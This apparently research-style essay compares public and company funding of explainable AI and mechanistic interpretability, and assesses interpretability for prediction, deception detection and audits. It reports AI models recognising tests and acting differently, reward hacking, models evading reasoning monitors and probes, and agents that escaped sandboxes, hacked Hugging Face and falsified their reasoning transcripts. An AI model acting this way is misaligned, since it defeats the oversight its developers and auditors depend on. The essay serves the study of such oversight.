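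The bigger difficulty for the "never late" view is that DARPA stopped funding its explainable AI programme. Gunning and Aha say the programme started in May 2017, with an 18-month phase followed by a 30-month one, so it was due to finish around May 2021. Anthropic published its first circuits paper seven months after that date. NSF issued its call after 21 months and made its grant to Northeastern after 36, and DARPA returned to the subject with AI Forge after 61. If XAI and mechanistic interpretability are one field, the American government entered it early and then cut back just before the research moved to language models.

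Another weakness of the headline comparison is that it dates industry's start by a research paper for mechanistic interpretability but by a product for XAI. IBM and Google must have had people working on explanations before they launched anything, and if either had a standing team by the summer of 2016, DARPA had no lead over company research.

Governments were early in both waves if the count starts from commercial use. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will be trying to apply interpretability commercially", so its main commercial use of interpretability still lay ahead. NSF had made its grant to Northeastern in May 2024, and the British government had published its discussion paper in October 2023. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team helped to put probes into the safeguards of Gemini, the company's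 main commercial model. It describes this as work done since an August 2024 update, so that use also came after the NSF grant.

So −36 and +54 should not be compared as if they measured the same thing. A contrast in who funded the early research is better supported. DARPA had been funding its teams for 16 months when IBM launched its explanation service. When NSF made its first large grant for research on model internals, company researchers had been publishing on circuits for more than four years. The exact number of months depends on what one counts, but government was a leading funder of early explainable AI research and came late to funding research on model internals.

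### Who had the models and the computing power

The XAI teams could mostly obtain or build the systems they wanted to explain. According to Gunning and Aha, the team led by UC Berkeley planned to demonstrate its methods on a driving simulator, the computer game StarCraft II and questions about pictures. A good university laboratory could do this with DARPA's money. By contrast, the most capable language models of the 2020s belonged to companies that kept the parameters private.

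This explains less of the early history than one might expect. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers studied an image classifier that anyone could download, so a university or government laboratory could have done the same work. The work mainly took time. Olah and colleagues describe "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons", which would be an unusual proposal to a grant committee when the community is divided on whether most neurons mean anything. OpenAI was willing to pay the salaries. The project was also open to outsiders from the start through a public chat channel, so secrecy did not keep academics away.

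Access to models mattered more once the research moved to commercial language models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model whose parameters only the company held. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Shah and colleagues tested circuit methods on Chinchilla, a Google model with 70 billion parameters, to learn how the model picks the matching letter once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question. No outside academic could have run that experiment without Google's permission.

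Similarly, some interpretability research needed a lot of computing power, but not all of it did. Anthropic said that training sparse autoencoders on larger models was computationally intensive, and it studied how best to divide its computing budget between more features and longer training. But it ran many of those tests on models with only one or four layers. Amodei says that outsiders can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources, and he has no obvious reason to understate how much computing power the work needs. DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a set of trained sparse autoencoders for two small open models. It chose those models partly because academics could work with them easily.

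I would therefore give models and computing power only part of the credit for the companies' lead.

 They account for its size on the largest models, but they don't explain why governments stayed away from the small ones.

### Who had a reason to do it

Motive is the more convincing explanation. In the first wave, the state was a customer and a legislator, and neither role required it to wait for companies to notice a problem.

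The law may even have helped create the market. IBM launched its explanation service four months after the GDPR began to apply. The service had many potential customers, as IBM counted more than 16,000 organisations in 20 industries using its Watson AI products. When the free toolkit followed in 2019, IBM's Saska Mojsilovic said in VentureBeat's *IBM Research launches explainable AI toolkit* that it would help businesses that must comply with regulations, and that organisations won't use AI unless they trust its decisions. Frey made a similar case for Google's service, which was for decision makers "in industries where confidence is critical".

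It is harder to show that DARPA influenced these products. Frey presents the service as part of Google's commitment to its own AI Principles and doesn't mention DARPA. Both companies could draw on the same academic research that had inspired DARPA's call, so the call could have come three years before a product without leading to it.

In the second wave, companies were worried before governments were. Amodei writes that AI training could produce systems that deceive people or seek power, and that asking a model about this is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic's founders were building the systems they worried about, and Olah was already working with them. In 2021 hardly any government office depended on a large language model, so officials had little reason to ask how one worked. Anthropic also hoped to win business in industries that value explanations. Amodei writes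 that opaque models can't be used in mortgage lending, for example, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

Companies also didn't always ask governments for money. In the same essay, Amodei wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices and to restrict exports of AI chips to China, but he didn't ask for public research funding. He asked other companies to put more resources into interpretability and encouraged academics to join the field. Policy groups such as the Institute for Progress didn't ask for federal money until 2025. Governments were slow partly because few people had told them they should support interpretability research.

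Being late had one advantage for governments. A large federal programme in 2023 might have committed several years of funding to sparse autoencoders, a method that DeepMind, one of its leading developers, was about to set aside. The programme might equally have exposed the method's faults sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that DeepMind's team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Shah and Farquhar explain that the team had tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, with mostly negative results. DARPA launched AI Forge six months after the paper was published, with a similar emphasis on practical use.

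### What a new field can expect

Two cases are far too few to estimate how long a new AI safety field will take to get public money. The comparison also excludes any field that governments never funded, so an average of the two would probably be too optimistic.

The two cases suggest that researchers may get support sooner if they can connect a new field with an agency's existing work. XAI offered officials help with jobs they already had, such as fielding weapons and protecting consumers, and it got public money before companies had much to sell. Mechanistic interpretability began with concerns about future AI systems, and had to wait for support until those concerns reached governments. The Action Plan connected interpretability with existing government work by presenting it as a military need.

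Of the 54 months between Anthropic's paper and AI Forge, 43 passed before the US government named the research as a priority. The British government had mentioned it 22 months after the paper, 21 months before the US government made it a priority. AI Forge followed 11 months after that. Its first finished results are due in late August 2027 at the earliest, at least 68 months after the paper.

The British government moved faster at the end. UK AISI's Alignment Project came only about four months after the institute stated its priority. It already had technical staff and a smaller grant scheme, so it didn't have to start from scratch. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart existed in 2021, which is a good reason to hope that governments will act sooner on the next field than they did on interpretability.

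If a field that started in December 2026 followed the same timetable, it would get its first government mention in October 2028 and a programme like AI Forge in June 2031. The first project results would arrive in August 2032 or later. If advanced AI is decades away, waiting four and a half years for a programme is an ordinary delay in public research. But Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Shah and Farquhar want their team's work to cover the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive AI research directly. If advanced AI arrives that soon, a new field could not count on a dedicated government programme starting in time to be useful.

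Even short delays may matter. Amodei argued that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether interpretability works by the time AI becomes transformative. The American government took 43 months to name the research in the Action Plan. Early funding also has more effect while a field is small. Mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions worldwide in 2024, so ten more would have enlarged it by a fifth.

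A new field should probably expect to rely on companies and charities for its first few years, and look for public money that doesn't depend on officials having heard of it. NSF's 2023 call asked for AI safety research in general, so it was open to research on model internals just 14 months after Anthropic's first circuits paper. That breadth alone wasn't enough to get such research funded, but the Northeastern grant succeeded as shared research equipment, which NSF could justify to many kinds of scientist.

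Governments also need researchers to hire. Sharkey and colleagues, who published their paper in January 2025, came from companies, universities and small research organisations. Joseph Bloom, one of the group, was then at Decode Research and went on to lead UK AISI's Model Transparency team.

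## Can interpretability research deliver what governments want from it?

Governments want interpretability research to make AI systems predictable in high-stakes use, to detect models that deceive people, and to produce evidence that an auditor or regulator can rely on. The White House stressed predictability in its Action Plan, while UK AISI has put more effort into deception. The EU's Code of Practice implies a need for evidence, since it calls for companies to give evaluators suitable access to a model's internals. By late 2026, interpretability methods had revealed things about commercial models that behavioural tests missed. They had done much less to make models predictable, and outsiders still had no good way to check a company's reported findings.

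### Predicting what a model will do

Some findings about a model's internals do yield predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, gives the example that if a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, removing that direction should make it answer requests it would normally refuse. But this predicts how the model will behave after it has been altered, while a defence ministry wants to know how an unaltered model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

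There is little evidence that looking inside a model helps predict its behaviour. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* describes a pilot on the smallest Gemma 2 model, which compared predictions from a probe on internal activity with predictions from features of the model's behaviour. On material unlike the training examples, the probe had a Brier score of 0.501 and the behavioural features 0.104. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect, and random guesses made with complete confidence score about 0.5. The pilot is weak evidence because it tested one small model and was run by a critic of mechanistic research, but its result counts against the White House's argument that understanding a model makes it easier to predict.

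Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott explain why this might be a general problem in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model has terabytes of parameters, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, its developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. So a readable explanation has to leave things out, and it tends to omit the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study models as meteorologists study weather, starting with large patterns rather than molecules.

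Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past disappointments. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. DeepMind's study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions took months of intensive work, and the components it identified explained less when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". They want the field to get less funding and safety plans to assume that it will fail.

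The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but few users need that. An officer investigating one misdirected convoy needs an account of one decision. The objection is most serious for prediction, because a forecast has to cover the rare cases too. The article's verdict on the field's record is less convincing now, since the most useful audits came after it appeared in May 2025. The article also presents a rival method, representation engineering, as the better way to examine a model. Hendrycks helped develop this method, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons.

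Anthropic's own research shows that no one is close to reading a frontier model like a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a network with a single layer. A network represents more features than it can keep separate, so a map of the connections between features includes strong links that do nothing useful or even make the model worse. Two features that never occur together in real text can look closely connected, and someone reading the map would infer a function that doesn't exist. Before this study, the researchers had not been able to identify particular links of this kind in a trained language model.

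### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Much of the hope for interpreting models rested on sparse autoencoders, and some of the best evidence against them comes from researchers who had spent most of 2024 working on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on detecting users who mean harm, a task a company might want done.

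The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples to identify, from the internal activity of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, whether the user wanted something harmful. To make this difficult, they added jailbreaks (phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The hardest test used 3,850 other examples from different collections, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training set.

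The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on this last test, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the model's activity at one layer by a weight and adds up the results.

The probe clearly outperformed the detectors built from autoencoder features. The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the hardest test. A detector using the best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations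 closed only about half the gap.

To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the model's activity from the autoencoder's features and trained a probe on the rebuilt version. On the hardest test, this probe scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activity, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the rival probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results kept disappearing once they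 looked hard for a strong baseline. An official choosing between grant proposals should therefore ask how well the simplest alternative performs.

The DeepMind result is evidence against one technique, though Hendrycks and Hiscott count it against interpretability as a whole. The winning probe is also a white-box method, and Smith and colleagues expect that probes could cheaply monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. That is encouraging for a government that mainly wants to detect such behaviour. However, the probe does not explain how the model recognises harmful intent, and it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas nobody has that many confirmed examples of a frontier model deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals.

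### Finding what a model does not say

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of an internal method correcting a behavioural test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the design from Anthropic's published account. The model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test.

The auditors looked for directions in the model's activity that might carry this suspicion. They found some of them by contrasting sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions by subtracting them from its activity while it ran. The model mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in 0 to 5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some of the directions. As a control, the auditors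 steered along random directions, which neither reduced the model's stated suspicion nor brought back the misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that the original results came merely from damage to the model.

People disagree about what the audit found. DeepMind's team says Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered version misbehaved no more often than the previous model, which did so about 11% of the time. The audit established that the original score of zero was misleadingly low, but not that the model was scheming.

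The result is awkward for both sides of the argument about the field. Sparse autoencoders again failed to beat a simple direction, despite years of work on them. The winning method is much closer to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to tracing circuits. DeepMind's team concludes that auditors can fix a broken test with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

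*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal activity in ordinary text. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of the activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description. Anthropic used the method in 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so.

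Researchers also tested the method on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents investigated the model, and those given the descriptions did better than the baselines. They could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign it, which matters because an outside auditor may never see a company's training data.

Training rewards the descriptions for being useful to the second copy but doesn't directly reward them for being true. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activity that produced it, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

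Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, a kind of cheating close to deception. A model that reward hacks satisfies the score without doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts across three open-weight models and three tests of AI agents. Its researchers used a few simple artificial coding examples to find an internal direction that accompanies the cheating. Ordinary web text about gaming speed tests also activates this direction strongly, which suggests that it represents something like the concept of cheating. Probes built on it caught cases that an AI monitor reading the models' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would make these results much more credible.

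None of these detectors was tested on a model that was trying to evade it. Henry, who builds probes himself, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a model in ordinary use doesn't have. DeepMind's Neel Nanda concedes the general point, but argues that a detector is worth having if it provides some signal and makes different mistakes from the other safeguards, even if it misses a good deal. That is a sensible standard for a company with several safeguards, but it falls far short of the worst-case guarantees UK AISI hopes for, because a model can be dishonest even when a detector like this finds nothing.

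### Why the companies changed course

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was turning away from full reverse-engineering. It gave two main reasons. First, models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers no longer had to rely on toy examples. Second, the work on full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and reason at length.

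The team also admitted that it had misjudged its progress. It had measured sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of features, and had improved that accuracy without learning whether the method was useful. It now ties each project to a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to spend no more than about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a proxy task.

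Anthropic's interpretability team shifted in the same direction a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of neural networks, but over the past year had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and also does some basic science.

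After Claude and other AI models carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation had prompted the action. Claude Mythos 5.2 could also solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey expects that people who read only a model's text will miss more.

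Critics fear that the field is giving up its most valuable aim. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. Yogesh worries more specifically that a team tracking both understanding and measurable results will end up pursuing only the results.

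Work on the ambitious programme continues, though. Turner and colleagues published their study of the one-layer network less than four months before Anthropic's update. Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that this claim is based on preliminary audits, and that Goodfire's graph of a trillion-parameter model covers only a hand-picked slice. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote OpenAI's first circuits paper in 2020.

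The change of course mostly brings the research closer to what governments asked for. In its second list of challenges for AI Forge, DARPA asks for early warning of failures and explanations of their causes, and Anthropic's new programme has nearly the same aims. But the change also weakens the case for publicly funding that work. DARPA justified AI Forge by saying that companies would neglect these problems, and the leading companies have now made some of them a priority for their own reasons.

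Public funding is now easier to justify for the slow, basic research that companies have cut back. AI Forge's one-year projects are badly suited to this work. Shared equipment such as the National Deep Inference Fabric is better, because a scientist can use it for years on a question with no obvious benefit. If DeepMind is right that complete reverse-engineering is unlikely to succeed, a government should make it a small part of its spending. But it would be a mistake for every funder to drop it in the same year.

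### When is an interpretation correct?

An engineer can use a probe without knowing why it works, but a regulator who blocks a model because of what someone found inside it will have to defend the finding. There is no agreed test of whether an interpretation is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct and that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

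A common experiment called activation patching shows how this can happen. Suppose researchers want to know which component of a model supplies "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. They save the model's internal activity on that question. Then they ask about Italy, and copy the saved activity of one component, *k*, into the second run. The component's score is:

Δ(*k*) = *F*(Italy question, with *k* copied from the France run) − *F*(Italy question)

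Here *F* measures how strongly the model favours "Paris". A large score suggests that the component carries the relevant information.

But the researchers have to choose *F*. A component might widen the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" but hardly change the probability of "Paris", because it also makes other words more likely. Lan and colleagues warn that such choices can change which components look most important. The second question matters too, since an odd one can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A high score doesn't show that a component is necessary, so researchers should also remove each one and check that the proposed mechanism works less well without it. Lan and colleagues also cite work suggesting a deeper problem, which is that several mechanisms may explain the same behaviour equally well.

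Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms of published work, and revise them at any time. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a further system would track which earlier results each claim depends on. Some early guidelines are simple enough for an official to use. A researcher should run the method on a randomised model and confirm that the finding disappears, report the cases where the method fails, and intervene in the model before claiming a cause. The paper compares this with medicine, where a framework called GRADE rates the quality of clinical evidence. It does not offer a finished standard, and it says that nobody should trust the new system until people have tested it in practice.

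Developing a standard for interpretability could take years, and the methods change within months. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. By October it had described an improved version that more reliably brings out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, so a standard written around the first version would already have needed revising. Publishing a standard may also help models evade the methods it describes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that models trained on descriptions of how people monitor written reasoning learned to evade the monitors. It is still unknown whether the same would happen with white-box methods, which examine a model's internals.

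Some researchers think the conceptual part of the problem can be solved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity. Ayonrinde worked at UK AISI, so at least one government institute has had a researcher thinking about this question. A definition would help regulators, but they also need to know how close the fit must be to justify a decision.

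Orgad and colleagues suggest judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested whether the action helps. The field does not yet fully meet this standard. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable. One benchmark found that prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

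This test suits DARPA or a company, which can see whether a tool helped. The Sonnet 4.5 audit passes it, because the result gave people a reason to distrust a perfect score. The test is less suitable for a regulator, because a finding can lead to a sensible decision and still be wrong about the mechanism, and a company that loses a sale over the finding will ask for proof. Orgad and colleagues answer that success in realistic use is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis. That is fair, but such evidence builds up over many uses, and a regulator may have to decide about one model before anyone has used it.

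### Auditors without access

Better standards would not help an auditor who can't examine the model. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions. But they could judge only whether Anthropic's account was convincing, and could not repeat its measurements. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

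The most serious incident of the year shows that investigators lack a reliable record of AI agents' reasoning. In July, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

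METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internals during or after the incident. Access alone might not have been enough, since the available techniques work poorly on long episodes of this kind. But it is hard to determine what a model was thinking from only an edited record of its reasoning.

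Open-weight models avoid the legal obstacle, but they can be expensive to study. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few outsiders can afford the computing power to study a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its internals instead. This might show that a conversation contained something suspicious, but not whether the closed model had detected it or what response it was planning.
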